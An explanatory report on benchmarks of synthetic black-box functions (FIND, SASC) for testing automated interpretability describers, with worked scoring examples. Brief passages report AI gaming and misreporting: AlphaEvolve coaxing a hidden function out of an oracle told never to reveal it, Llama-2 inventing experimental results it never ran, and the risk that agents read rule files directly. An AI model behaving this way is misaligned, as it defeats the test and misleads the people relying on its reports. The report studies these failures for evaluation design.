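# Benchmarks of synthetic black-box functions for testing automated function description

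## Why describers are tested on functions with known rules

Benchmarks of synthetic black-box functions test software that explains other software. Benchmark designers write a function that follows a rule and hide the rule from an automated system. The system feeds inputs to the function, reads the outputs, and describes what the function appears to do. The designers then compare this description with the rule. The best-known suite is FIND (Function Interpretation and Description), which Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) built at MIT. It comes from interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what happens inside trained neural networks.

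A neural network is made up of a very large number of small units called neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers from earlier neurons and produces one number, its activation. No programmer decides what a neuron responds to, because that emerges in training. To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers used to collect the inputs that activated it most strongly and guess what they had in common, which is slow for one neuron and infeasible for millions. In May 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to write a short explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older language model.

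Automatic description has since become routine. Much of it now concerns features, which are patterns of activation that a second network, a sparse autoencoder, extracts from the network under study. A language model reads the texts that activate a feature most and writes a label, which researchers and auditors then rely on (Karne, 2026, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*). Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*) trained a model to turn a whole vector of activations into English prose. They used it in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release.

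### No answer key for a real neuron

If a language model describes a neuron as responding to "years between 2000 and 2003", there is no specification to check the description against, because nobody designed the neuron. Researchers have had to use substitutes for ground-truth labels. Gordon (2024), in *AI agents help explain other AI systems*, calls the lack of such labels a long-standing problem in the field, and *SynthSAEBench* (2026) is motivated by the same problem for features.

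One substitute is expert judgment. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) compared an automated agent's descriptions with published human analyses and found problems with both. Earlier researchers had labeled one component a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the preceding word or word fragment. In 150 new text samples, the preceding token received the most attention only 42 percent of the time, so an agent that disagreed with the published label may well have been right. Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind the agent, could also recite one of the published analyses from memory without running any experiments. The agent probably did not rely on memory alone, since its accuracy fell when the researchers added heavy noise to its experimental results. Still, a match with the experts' analysis did not prove that the agent had discovered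 anything.

Labels written by another model are cheaper than human-written ones but no more authoritative. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) scores new explanations by their agreement with existing labels from Neuronpedia, a public directory of features. The paper acknowledges that those labels are inferred from examples, so agreement with them does not establish that an explanation is correct.

A third approach tests an explanation by its predictions, without a reference description. In OpenAI's scheme, GPT-4 uses an explanation to predict how strongly the neuron will respond to various pieces of text, and the score depends on how well those predictions correlate with the real activations. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, show how a false explanation can get a perfect score. For example, a neuron might fire only on "2000" but be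 described as firing on "2000 and 2001". The scoring uses five text samples in which the neuron fires strongly and five random ones, so the error shows up only if one of the random samples contains "2001". If one text in a thousand does, the chance of catching the error is about half a percent. Huang and colleagues also took 300 explanations that had scored at least 0.8 and tested them on inputs chosen to expose mistakes. The neurons fired on only 64 percent of the inputs where the explanations implied that they would.

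Some claims about a network can be checked against a known answer. For example, descriptions from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' system at Anthropic sometimes name a king whom the input text never mentions, and anyone can catch this by reading the text. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) applies that check at scale and reports that a describer working on an ordinary control model named context words truthfully at a rate of only 0.06. The Anthropic system was also used to detect whether a model privately suspects that it is being tested, which cannot be confirmed by reading the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say they cannot check such readings against ground truth and rely on indirect evidence.

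### Planting the rule

Testers can avoid these problems by writing the function themselves, because they then know its correct description. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) list testing on known ground truth among the ways to tell a faithful explanation from a merely plausible one, and they say the field has often failed to make this distinction.

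In this report, the *interpreter* is the system under test, which examines the hidden function and describes it. It has *black-box access*, meaning it can choose inputs and see outputs but cannot see code, weights or internal activations. Each input is a *query*, and a single call may contain several queries. The *ground-truth rule* is the definition that the makers used to build the function. The *domain* is the set of inputs that the rule covers, such as country names or the numbers between two limits.

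An obvious objection to these benchmarks is that people plant only rules they can write down. OpenAI warned in 2023 that a real neuron may behave in ways that no short description captures, or may represent something for which humans have no word, and no benchmark maker will plant a rule of the second kind. Schwettmann and colleagues accept this and describe FIND as a test of capabilities that are necessary but not sufficient. An interpreter that recovers a planted rule might still be hopeless on a real network, but if it misses a simple exception in a function about capitals, that is a fairly good reason not to trust its account of a neuron.

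### Words, code and predictions

An interpreter can answer in words or in code. Code is easy to check because the tester can run it next to the hidden function and compare outputs. Words are easier to read but more ambiguous. Huang and colleagues point out that English speakers do not agree on whether "between X and Y" includes X and Y, and remark that "the explanations often need their own explanations". But code can also fail to explain a function, since a long table of countries and outputs could reproduce it perfectly without stating the principle behind it.

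The tester also has to decide what to grade. One option is to grade the description itself, by having a judge decide whether it means the same thing as the ground-truth rule. The judge must notice small differences. When Schwettmann and colleagues tried GPT-4 as the judge, it treated "selective for inputs related to transportation" and "selective for inputs related to road transportation" as descriptions of the same function.

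The other option is to grade the predictions that follow from the description, but the grade then depends heavily on the measure used. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives a small example. Six pictures show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron fires on the first three. The right description is "pets". If the measure is only the share of firing pictures that fit the description, "animals" scores 1, the same as "pets". If it is only the share of pictures fitting the description that make the neuron fire, "dogs" also scores 1, although it leaves out the cat. A measure that penalizes both mistakes divides the number of pictures that both fit the description and make the neuron fire by the number that do either. It gives 1 for "pets", 0.67 for "dogs" and 0.5 for "animals".

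### A toy case: country to capital, except in South America

Schwettmann and colleagues introduce their benchmark with a function that maps a country to its capital but returns "undefined" for countries in South America. The function is simple enough to work through by hand. The table lists eight queries, the correct output for each, and one rival hypothesis that each output rules out.

| Query | Output | A rival that this answer eliminates |
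|---|---|---|
| Japan | Tokyo | The function returns a country's currency |
| Mexico | Mexico City | It works only for countries in Asia |
| Australia | Canberra | It returns the largest city |
| Peru | undefined | It returns the capital of every country |
| Cuba | Havana | It fails on names of four letters |
| Argentina | undefined | Peru is the only exception |
| Guyana | undefined | It fails only on the Spanish- and Portuguese-speaking countries of South America |
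| Panama | Panama City | It fails on every mainland country south of Mexico |

The queries for Japan and Mexico suggest the general rule, which maps a country to its capital. But Tokyo and Mexico City are also the largest cities in their countries, so "country to largest city" remains possible until a query such as Australia or Canada rules it out. Peru is the first query that falls under the exception, and it returns "undefined". FIND's functions of this type also return "undefined" for inputs that are not countries, so an interpreter that has already tried "ruby" might conclude that the function just treats Peru as an unrecognized input. Only the later queries, some inside South America and some just outside it, show which countries the exception covers.

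An interpreter may never query a South American country. South America has 12 of the 193 member states of the United Nations, so an interpreter that picks five member states at random has a 72 percent chance of missing the continent. With ten picks the chance is 52 percent, and with twenty it is 26 percent. An interpreter that tries only countries like France, Germany, Japan and India will learn nothing about the exception, however many it tries. Ten correct capitals in a row support the general rule and seem to the interpreter like strong confirmation, but they give no evidence about the part of the domain where the rule fails.

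A better plan would be to try one country from each continent, which finds this exception in at most six or seven queries. But that plan works because the exception happens to follow a continent. Had the makers exempted countries whose names begin with S, a tour of the continents could easily miss it. To search well, an interpreter already needs some idea of what exceptions look like. (Later work on hidden Python functions treats the choice of the next query more formally.)

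The tester can miss the exception too. "Country to capital", with no exception, gives the right output for 181 of the 193 countries, so a tester who samples countries evenly will give this incomplete description a score of about 94 percent. If half the sample comes from South America, the score falls to 50 percent. Having a judge grade the wording may not help, because GPT-4 rated "maps countries to capitals" and "maps countries to capitals except in South America" as highly similar.

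Real networks have similar gaps. Karne took features whose labels name a topic and checked whether they still responded when the same sentence appeared in Serbian, which people write in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. The features missed the Serbian sentence up to four times as often as they missed an English rewording, and they missed the Cyrillic version more often than the Latin one, even though the two differ only in script. Even if a label names the topic correctly, a reader can't tell from it which inputs the feature will miss.

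### Why finitely many answers never settle the rule

Choosing better queries would not remove the problem in the toy case. Suppose a hidden function on numbers returns 1, 4 and 9 for the inputs 1, 2 and 3. The natural guess is x², but x² + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) gives the same three answers because the added product is zero at each of those inputs. The two functions differ at 4, where the first gives 16 and the second gives 22. Querying 4 would distinguish them, but multiplying the added product by (x − 4) gives a new function that matches x² at all four inputs. The same method works for any finite list of queries, so there are always infinitely many functions that fit the answers seen so far but give different outputs for the next input.

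If a function's domain is finite, such as the names of 193 countries, an interpreter could learn its output for every name by querying them all. It would still not know what the function does with "Yugoslavia", "Holland" or a misspelled "Urugay", and the benchmark's makers must decide whether these belong to the domain. It also could not distinguish between two definitions that give the same output for every name. For example, "undefined for countries in South America" and "undefined for the following twelve countries" are different code with identical outputs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes the general point that tests of behavior count two mechanisms as equally faithful if they always give the same output, regardless of their internal workings. It would be unfair to mark down an interpreter with only black-box access for choosing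 the "wrong" one of such a pair.

So every test of this kind rests on assumptions that the queries cannot supply, including some about which rules are plausible. FIND's instructions call for "a good simple description" that explains most of the function's behavior, and this preference for simplicity, not the data, favors x² over its rivals. In the toy case, "country to capital" already explains most of the behavior, so a description could meet that standard without mentioning the exception. The instructions therefore add that the usual rule may fail somewhere in the domain and ask the interpreter to describe where, which is a substantial hint that researchers don't get when they study a real neuron.

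Other assumptions concern which inputs count. FIND gives interpreters a range of −128 to 128 for testing its numeric functions and scores their code on that range, so a function's behavior at 10,000 doesn't affect the result. The choice of inputs is harder to avoid when descriptions are in words. Huang and colleagues note that a phrase such as "years between 2000 and 2003" covers an infinite set of strings, including "the year before 2002", and that a test must replace this set with a short list. They consider the choice of strings an important experimental detail. In their example of the neuron that fires only on "2000", the false description passes or fails depending on whether "2001" is on the list.

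*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) ranks the evidence for a feature's description. It rates selected activating examples alone as weak evidence and successful predictions on unseen examples as moderate. Stronger evidence requires testing hard cases, chosen because a similar but wrong description would predict them incorrectly. For example, if a function returns the capital of every country except Peru, then Peru is a hard case for the description "country to capital". A tester who built the exception into the function knows to include Peru, but a tester studying a real neuron must first find out whether it has any exceptions.

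## Synthetic text modules with noise added (SASC, 2023)

In 2023, OpenAI scored GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2's neurons, and the vast majority did poorly. A low score is ambiguous, because GPT-4 may have missed a simple pattern or the neuron may not have had one. To rule out the second possibility, the same team made 19 "neuron puzzles" (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*). Each puzzle imitates the record of a neuron and consists of an explanation and a collection of sentences in which every token (a word or piece of a word) has an activation set by hand to fit the explanation. Each puzzle also includes false explanations, so it can test whether a scoring method ranks the true explanation above the false ones.

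Rajan Troll provided a human baseline for the puzzles, but a later comparison covers only models. In *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) tried several ways of showing the activations to GPT-4 and used embeddings to measure how close its answers came to the true explanations. Embeddings are lists of numbers that a model computes for texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, GPT-4 averaged 0.856 with OpenAI's original prompt and 0.866 with a shorter one that listed the most activating tokens after the text. With only 19 puzzles, such differences are at the edge of statistical significance. It is also hard to tell whether 0.856 is a good score, because when Lee and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's explanations of randomly chosen real neurons with OpenAI's published ones,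 the similarity was still 0.82, although most of those published explanations score poorly.

A puzzle also gives activations only for the sentences on its list, so it is not a function, and an interpreter cannot test a hypothesis on a new sentence. The interpreter has only *exemplars*, meaning inputs supplied in advance rather than ones it chooses.

### Modules made from a keyphrase

In *Explaining Black Box Text Modules in Natural Language with Language Models*, from the same month, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023) tested their interpreter, SASC (Summarize and Score), on 54 synthetic "text modules" they had built. A text module is a function that takes in any text and returns a single number. It could be a neuron in a language model or a fitted model of how a small region of the brain responds to speech.

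Each module has a hidden keyphrase *k*, such as "sarcasm" or "regime change". An embedding model called Instructor converts the keyphrase and the input text *x* into embeddings, *e*(*k*) and *e*(*x*), and the module returns the negative of the distance between them:

f(x) = −‖e(x) − e(k)‖

The output is never above zero, and it gets closer to zero as the input gets closer in meaning to the keyphrase. The response is therefore graded, like that of many real neurons. The keyphrases summarize existing text datasets. For example, "sarcasm" summarizes a dataset of texts that contain irony.

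These modules take little effort to build, but their official descriptions fit them only loosely. Strictly, the ground-truth rule is the formula, and the keyphrase is an informal description of it. For example, the module for "ungrammatical" responds to texts whose embeddings lie near that of the word "ungrammatical". A sentence about grammar lessons might well be closer to that word than a sentence with a grammatical mistake. Singh and colleagues tested every module on five phrases related to each keyphrase and found that the modules reliably responded more to their own phrases than to the others. Still, they say that some of SASC's failures may come from modules that represent their keyphrases imperfectly.

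The 54 modules also contain only 50 different functions, because four keyphrases appear twice. For example, one dataset concerns support for environmentalists and another concerns opposition to them, but both modules have the keyphrase "environmentalism", so they return the same output for every input. They differ only in the text from which SASC draws its phrases.

### How SASC arrives at a description

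SASC extracts every distinct run of three consecutive words from a corpus of text, feeds each one to the module, and keeps the 50 with the highest outputs. It picks 30 of these at random, to avoid relying too heavily on the very top ones, and sends them to a helper language model (GPT-3 in 2023) with the question "What is a common theme among these phrases?" GPT-3 produced five candidate explanations per module. In one of the brain models, for example, the top phrases included "sliced cucumber", "cut the apples" and "sauteed shiitake", and the resulting explanation was "food preparation".

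The second step tests the candidates on new text. For each candidate, GPT-3 writes ten sentences related to the explanation (Text⁺) and ten unrelated ones (Text⁻), and SASC runs all twenty through the module. The explanation score is the difference between the two average outputs, measured in standard deviations:

score = [mean of f(Text⁺) − mean of f(Text⁻)] / σ_f

Here σ_f is the standard deviation of the module's outputs over the corpus. Suppose σ_f is 0.05 and, for the candidate "sports", the module's output averages −0.45 on related sentences and −0.60 on unrelated ones. The difference is 0.15, and dividing it by σ_f gives a score of 3. SASC returns the candidate with the highest score, along with that score.

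SASC uses almost all of its queries in the first step. Testing five candidates with twenty sentences each takes 100 queries, whereas a corpus can contain millions of phrases (though in the synthetic tests, results levelled off at about 100,000). SASC therefore makes little use of the freedom to choose inputs that black-box access gives it. The corpus fixes the phrases before SASC has any hypothesis, and the sentences written afterwards only rank the five candidates. If all five are wrong, SASC still returns one of them, with a low score as the only warning.

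### Three conditions

Singh and colleagues ran SASC under three conditions and compared it with plain summarization, which is SASC's first step without the scoring. The table gives the share of modules for which each method recovered the keyphrase, averaged over three runs. The standard errors are between 0.02 and 0.04.

| Condition | Source of the phrases | Noise | SASC | Summarization alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
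| Default | The module's own dataset | None | 0.883 | 0.753 |
| Restricted corpus | A dataset picked at random from the 54 | None | 0.667 | 0.540 |
| Noisy module | The module's own dataset | Three standard deviations, in the first step only | 0.679 | 0.456 |

The default condition makes the task easier. The sports module, for example, gets its phrases from text about sports, so someone might guess "sports" from a random handful of them without running the module. The paper has no baseline that shows how often such guesses would be right. The default condition does isolate the effect of the scoring step when the phrases are good, which is a gain of 13 percentage points, or about seven of the 54 modules.

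The restricted corpus tests how much SASC depends on having relevant phrases. Singh and colleagues note that it is difficult to arrive at a mathematical explanation from a corpus that contains no math. SASC and plain summarization both lost a little over 21 points, and the gap between them stayed at 13 points. The scoring step therefore did not make up for the poorer phrases, as expected, since it can only choose among the candidates it is given. Perhaps surprisingly, SASC still succeeded two times out of three. Presumably even a corpus on another subject contains some phrases related to the keyphrase, and ranking phrases by the module's output puts those first.

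In the noisy condition, Singh and colleagues added random Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to each output in the first step, with a standard deviation of 3σ_f, three times that of the outputs themselves. The noise therefore has nine times the variance of the outputs, and only a tenth of the variation among phrases comes from the module. In a corpus of 5,000 phrases whose outputs follow a bell curve, the top 50 would average 2.7 standard deviations above the mean without noise. With the noise, most of the top 50 would rank there by chance, and the true outputs of those 50 would average only about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean. GPT-3 then has to find the theme in a list with many irrelevant phrases. Plain summarization lost 30 points and SASC lost 20.

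SASC probably did better because the noise was added only in the first step, so the 100 test sentences got accurate outputs. If the same noise had affected those outputs too, each explanation score would have had a random error of about 1.3 standard deviations (3 × √(1/10 + 1/10)), and the difference between two candidates' scores would have had an error of about 1.9. SASC's explanations of components in a real network scored 1.77 on average, so noise of that size would often have decided which candidate won. The figure of 0.679 therefore shows that SASC can pick a good candidate from a noisy list when the test outputs are accurate. It is unknown how SASC would do on a module that is noisy throughout, but it would surely do worse with only ten sentences on each side.

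The choice of helper model mattered less than the corpus or the noise. In the default condition, replacing GPT-3 with LLaMA-2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, in either of its two jobs lowered the score by only one to three points. Two older methods did far worse. One uses the module's gradients, which measure how small changes to the input would change the output, to construct inputs that make that output as large as possible. It recovered only 9 percent of the keyphrases, even though it requires more access to the module than SASC does. The other sorts phrases into 100 topics learned in advance and recovered 11 percent.

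### What counted as a correct answer

A program graded each explanation by looking for accepted words, and a person then corrected its errors, which were relatively rare. "Defining or explaining something" counted as correct for the keyphrase "definition". "Negative language and criticism" counted as wrong for "derogatory", which seems strict, and "language" counted as wrong for "ungrammatical".

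The program's check was also lenient because some modules with contrasting meanings shared a list of accepted words. "Grammar" would have passed for both "grammatical" and "ungrammatical", and "women" for both "sexist" and "feminism". An explanation could therefore get the topic right, miss which side of it the module was meant to be on, and still count as correct unless the human grader objected. Singh and colleagues also ran a stricter check, using a second embedding model to compare each explanation with all 54 true ones. The correct match was the closest in 81.5 percent of cases, while human grading marked 88.3 percent of explanations correct. The correct match was among the closest two in 88.9 percent of cases, so some of the misses may be confusions between modules with similar descriptions.

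The failure on "ungrammatical" has at least two plausible causes. First, three words are rarely enough to show that a sentence is ungrammatical, since almost any three-word fragment is incomplete. Singh and colleagues suggest that this limitation of short phrases explains some of the failures. Second, the module may respond to any text about language. If so, "language" describes it better than the official answer does, and the grade is wrong.

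### Narrow descriptions and missing exceptions

In all three conditions, explanations with higher scores were more often correct, so someone studying a real network could discard the low-scoring ones. But Oikarinen and colleagues class the score as a close variant of mean activation difference, which they advise against relying on alone. Mean activation difference is the average activation on inputs that fit a description minus the average on inputs that don't. The researchers tested 18 measures by corrupting a correct set of labels, either removing half at random or adding wrong ones, and checking whether each measure fell. Mean activation difference was among those that failed this test.

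A description that is too narrow can still score well. For example, if 100 of 10,000 texts are about sports and a neuron's activation is 1 on those and 0 on the rest, "sports" gets a difference of 1. A description that covers only 50 of the sports texts gets 1 − 50/9,950, or about 0.995. SASC has the same problem. If few of the sentences written as "unrelated to football" mention other sports, "football" can score about as well as "sports". The accuracy figures in the table come from a person comparing each explanation with the keyphrase, not from this score, but SASC did use the score to choose which candidate to submit.

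Singh and colleagues acknowledge three limitations of SASC. It assumes that a short description of the module exists, which rules out modules that respond to many unrelated things. It describes only the inputs the module responds to most strongly. It also works from short phrases, so it misses patterns that depend on a word's position or on a long context. The synthetic modules don't test these limitations, because each has a keyphrase and responds most strongly to text similar to it. SASC got about one in eight of these modules wrong, even though they are close to its ideal case.

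The procedure would almost certainly miss an exception like the one for South America, because no part of it looks for inputs where the output is unexpectedly low. If a module responded to every sport except tennis, the top 50 phrases would be about other sports, GPT-3 would suggest "sports", and perhaps one of its ten test sentences would mention tennis. The score would then fall by about a tenth, too little to arouse suspicion.

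Singh and colleagues also applied SASC to BERT, a language model from 2018, for which the correct explanations were not known. They compared the explanation scores of SASC's descriptions of BERT's internal components with those of 31 descriptions that human researchers had written earlier. SASC scored higher 61 percent of the time, with a mean of 1.6 against 1.0. The comparison favors SASC because it had chosen each of its explanations from five candidates by taking the one with the highest score. The score may also underrate explanations that describe the form of a text. One human explanation, "repetitive structure detector", scored −0.36, while SASC's "versions or translations" scored 0.98 for the same component. To test the human explanation, GPT-3 had to write text similar to the concept of a repetitive structure detector, and it may well have written about repetition instead of writing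 repetitively.

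## FIND's design and its numeric functions

Singh and colleagues' modules all follow one kind of rule, without exceptions. FIND, which Schwettmann and colleagues released in June 2023, a month after SASC, is much larger and deliberately includes functions with exceptions. Of its 2,275 functions, 1,000 are numeric functions, which turn one number into another, and 1,000 are string functions, which alter text. The other 275 are *synthetic neural modules*, in which a prompted language model imitates a neuron or a larger component of a network.

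Schwettmann and colleagues wrote a generator for FIND's numeric and string functions. It picks from a stock of *atomic functions* they wrote, which are basic operations such as a sine or a string reversal, and draws the settings at random. It often adds a complication, such as joining two atomic functions into a *composition* or applying a *domain corruption*, which makes the function depart from its general rule in one region of its inputs. The generator is public, so other researchers can use it to make new functions of the same kinds.

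Numeric functions are relevant to the study of language models because neural networks learn to compute them. Schwettmann and colleagues cite a small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) that had learned to use trigonometry to do modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face. Numeric functions are also practical for a benchmark because a tester can calculate exactly how far an answer is from the truth.

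### One command and a conversation

Each FIND function is a separate Python script that prints an output for every input it receives. The interpreter gets the script's name and a single command for running it. When the interpreter ends a message with that command, a plug-in runs the script and returns the input-output pairs in the next message. The interpreter can then send more queries or write its final answer, which ends the run. Schwettmann and colleagues use the term *automated interpretability agent* (AIA) for a language model that works in this way, choosing its own queries, revising its hypotheses and writing the description without human help.

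The final answer for a numeric function consists of a description of the function in words, the limits of any interval where it behaves unexpectedly, and Python code that approximates it. The published success rate for numeric functions depends only on the code.

Besides the hint about exceptions, the instructions for this family include warnings that the output could be noisy and that the function may combine several operations. They also explicitly allow the interpreter to query the same input more than once, which is the obvious way to detect noise. Together these hints cover almost every complication in the numeric family. Failing to report an odd interval is therefore more serious than it may seem, because the interpreter was told to look for one.

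Schwettmann and colleagues tested four models as agents, with no extra training for the task: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and the 13-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama-2. Across the whole benchmark, GPT-4 averaged 4.1 exchanges with a function before it answered, GPT-3.5 averaged 2.1, and both Llama-2 models averaged 1.4. The models stopped early even though no conversation exceeded the length that its model could handle. However, one exchange can include a hundred queries or more.

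The Llama-2 models often ran no experiments. In the appendix to the preprint *A Function Interpretation Benchmark for Evaluating Interpretability Methods*, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) reproduce a run in which the 13-billion-parameter version faced a module that responds to words about journalism. In a single message, before the script had returned anything, the model offered to run experiments, asked for a list of words to test, and invented results, such as 0.8 for "dog" and 0.3 for "house". It concluded that the function was selective for physical objects. The researchers tried several prompts to get Llama-2 to do the task and kept the best one. Because Llama-2 often had no data, its low scores are weak evidence of how well it can infer a rule from data.

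### The headline figure

Schwettmann and colleagues report that the best agent failed to describe 48 percent of FIND's functions adequately. They do not explain how they averaged this figure over the function families, which matters because GPT-4's success rates range from 0.23 to 0.82. The lowest and highest rates both come from the string functions, which have two tests. One test runs the interpreter's code, and in the other a judge uses the written description to pick the true example from three.

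If every function counts equally, GPT-4's published rates without exemplars imply that it failed on 68 percent of the benchmark when the code test scores the string functions, and on 42 percent when the judge does. The headline figure can't be much more precise than Gordon's "almost half", and the rates for separate families are more useful.

### No rerun with later models

All of these results date from 2023, and there appears to be no published rerun of FIND with a model from 2025 or 2026. The figures measure how GPT-4 and its contemporaries performed and can't be used to estimate how a current model would do.

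After FIND, the team moved on to real networks. MIT CSAIL, where most of the team worked, lists as a successor MAIA (2024), an agent that writes Python programs using ready-made interpretability tools. Three members of the FIND team also helped build the agent that Haklay and colleagues compared with published human analyses. That agent averaged 14.2 tool calls in 4.5 rounds per component, and it matched the human analyses about as well as its underlying model did when given a fixed set of experimental results and one pass to answer. The comparison is relevant to the case for letting interpreters choose their own queries, but the components had no planted rule, so it can't replace a rerun of FIND.

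The closest later test on hidden numeric functions is a game in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves programs by trial and selection, had to produce a program that could identify hidden functions of one real number. The program paid one unit of an imaginary currency to evaluate the function at a point, or ten units to ask a simple question of an "oracle", a language model that knew the function. The game ended after five wrong guesses. The researchers used about a hundred functions so that a program could not win by specializing in one type.

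The oracle's instructions were never to reveal the whole function. AlphaEvolve eventually found queries that made the oracle reveal it anyway, for instance in a reply about whether "the function 1/(x+6) is periodic". From then on, the best programs were the ones that extracted the function this way fastest, and a high score was no longer evidence of skill at inferring functions from data.

FIND's numeric functions can't leak in this way, because they return only numbers. But each function's rule is written in plain code in the script that the interpreter runs. This was harmless in 2023 because the interpreter's only command ran the script without displaying it. An agent with ordinary access to a computer could open the file, so anyone rerunning FIND today would have to block that. Generating new functions would also help, because the original files have been on the internet since 2023 and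 a later model may have seen them in training.

### How the generator makes a numeric function

The atomic numeric functions include ones that any scientific software library provides, such as straight lines, absolute values, square roots, reciprocals and sine waves. They also include functions that neural networks use internally, such as ReLU, which returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. The generator first draws settings specific to the function, such as the period of a wave. It then draws a scale, which multiplies the output, and a bias, which is added to it. Schwettmann and colleagues report that the scale and bias are random whole numbers between −30 and 30.

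Four complications each affect 15 percent of the family.

| Complication | What the generator does |
|---|---|
| Composition | Adds or multiplies two atomic functions |
| Noise | Adds a random number to every output |
| Domain corruption | Replaces the outputs in one region with values close to the function's average |
| Approximation | Trains a small neural network to imitate the function and hides the network instead |

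If each share refers to all 1,000 functions and no function has two complications, 400 functions have none. An interpreter could therefore do fairly well on this family without handling noise or exceptions.

FIND composes numeric functions only by adding or multiplying them, while it composes string functions in the usual mathematical sense, by feeding the output of one into another. The generator draws the parts of a numeric composition from a shorter list of simple functions, such as lines, polynomials, steps and square waves. Some of the results are no harder than an atomic function. For example, the sum of two straight lines is a straight line, so no query could reveal that the generator had added two.

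The noise follows one of three distributions, which an interpreter can distinguish by repeating a query. For example, the function 3x + 2 has a true output of 32 at x = 10. Poisson noise is always a non-negative whole number, so the repeated outputs might be 33, 35, 32 and 34. Uniform noise spreads the outputs evenly between two limits, while normal noise bunches them in the middle, with an occasional value far away. Telling uniform from normal noise probably takes dozens of repeats, but an interpreter can request them all in a single call. Poisson noise also raises the average output, so an interpreter that averages its repeats without checking their pattern will overestimate the constant term. The published success rate doesn't count whether an interpreter names the right kind of noise, although Schwettmann and colleagues suggest that other researchers could score this separately.

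To corrupt a function, the generator picks an interval that starts between −100 and 100 and is either 5 to 20 units long or unbounded in one direction. It then replaces the function's values inside the interval or, in some cases, everywhere outside it. The replacement values are random but stay close to the function's average, so the corrupted part of the graph looks nearly flat.

This makes some corruptions easy to see and others almost invisible. The absolute value function |x| averages 64 over the range from −128 to 128. If the generator corrupts it between 100 and 112, the output drops suddenly from 100 to about 64, and anyone who queries that interval will notice. If it corrupts the same function between 61 and 67, no output changes by more than about 3. Corrupting a constant function adds only a slight jitter to the outputs, because the function's average is the constant itself.

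Approximations imitate how real networks learn a function from examples and get it slightly wrong. The generator trains a two-layer ReLU network on 10,000 points between −100 and 100, but scoring runs from −128 to 128, so about 22 percent of the scored range lies outside the training data. A ReLU network's graph is made of straight pieces, so a network that has learned a wave between −100 and 100 will leave the wave somewhere beyond those limits and continue in a straight line. If the tester compares answers with the network's outputs, code that correctly describes the original wave will give the wrong values there. It isn't obvious whether the original function or the trained network should count as the ground-truth rule.

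### GPT-4 looks for a drop

Schwettmann and colleagues print one complete conversation between GPT-4 and a numeric function. The hidden function was

f(x) = −4.5 · tanh((2π/5.9)(x − 5.7)) + 5.2

The function tanh is a smooth S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. With these settings, the curve is upside down. It stays at about 9.7 for most of the lower half of the range, falls steeply between about 3 and 8, and then stays at about 0.7. The settings are not whole numbers, so the rule about −30 to 30 can't hold for every example.

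GPT-4 began with five queries, two of them just outside the permitted range. The function returned 9.7 at −129 and −128, 9.69995 at 0, and 0.7 at 128 and 129. Six more queries gave 9.7 at −110, −100 and −50 and 0.7 at 50, 100 and 110. GPT-4 inferred that the function changes somewhere between −50 and 50, so in its third call it queried all 101 whole numbers in that interval.

Up to this point the search was excellent. GPT-4 had sampled the whole range coarsely, found where the output changes, and examined that part closely. In the third call, the output falls from 8.05 at an input of 5 to 3.81 at 6, 1.23 at 7 and 0.76 at 8.

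GPT-4 then misread them. It concluded that the function returns 9.7 up to −6, decreases "with some noise" between −6 and 0, and returns 0.7 above 0. The drop is actually above 0, and the function has no noise. GPT-4's code returns 0.7 for an input of 0, although its first call had returned 9.69995 for that input. GPT-4 could have caught the mistake by comparing its code with its data, but the procedure did not require this, and the only command GPT-4 had was for running the hidden function.

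Rott Shaham, quoted by Gordon, says that agents overlook details in noisy or irregular regions, probably because they sample too little there. That can't explain this error, since GPT-4 had several outputs from the middle of the drop. The hints in the instructions may also have contributed. They told GPT-4 to watch for noisy intervals of unexpected behavior, and it reported an ordinary smooth decline as one. The published success rate doesn't penalize this kind of false alarm.

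### The pass mark

To grade the code, Schwettmann and colleagues use the *normalized mean-squared error* (NMSE). This is the average squared error of the interpreter's code, divided by the average squared output of the true function:

NMSE = average of (f(x) − g(x))² / average of f(x)²

Here f is the hidden function, g is the interpreter's code, and the averages run over inputs from −128 to 128. Perfect code scores 0, and code that always returns zero scores 1. An answer passes if its NMSE is below 0.1, so its typical error must be less than about 32 percent of the output's typical size (the square root of 0.1 is 0.316).

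By this standard, GPT-4 succeeded on 33 percent of the numeric functions, GPT-3.5 on 12 percent, the larger Llama-2 model on 1 percent, and the smaller one on none. In these tests, the agents chose all their own queries. Schwettmann and colleagues also gave interpreters ready-made exemplars, but only for the synthetic neural modules.

Dividing the error by the size of the output makes sense in principle because the benchmark's functions have random scales. An error of 5 is trivial for a function whose outputs are in the thousands but serious for one that stays between −1 and 1. However, the averages cover the whole range, so a large error in a small region may barely affect the score. The worked scores from here on are calculations from the published rules, not results that Schwettmann and colleagues reported.

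GPT-4's code in the tanh conversation is badly wrong between about −6 and 6, where it puts the drop too early, and almost exactly right everywhere else. The squared error summed over the range is about 521, and the squared output sums to about 12,600. The NMSE is therefore 0.041, which passes comfortably. The code would have passed even with a sudden drop 15 units away from the true one.

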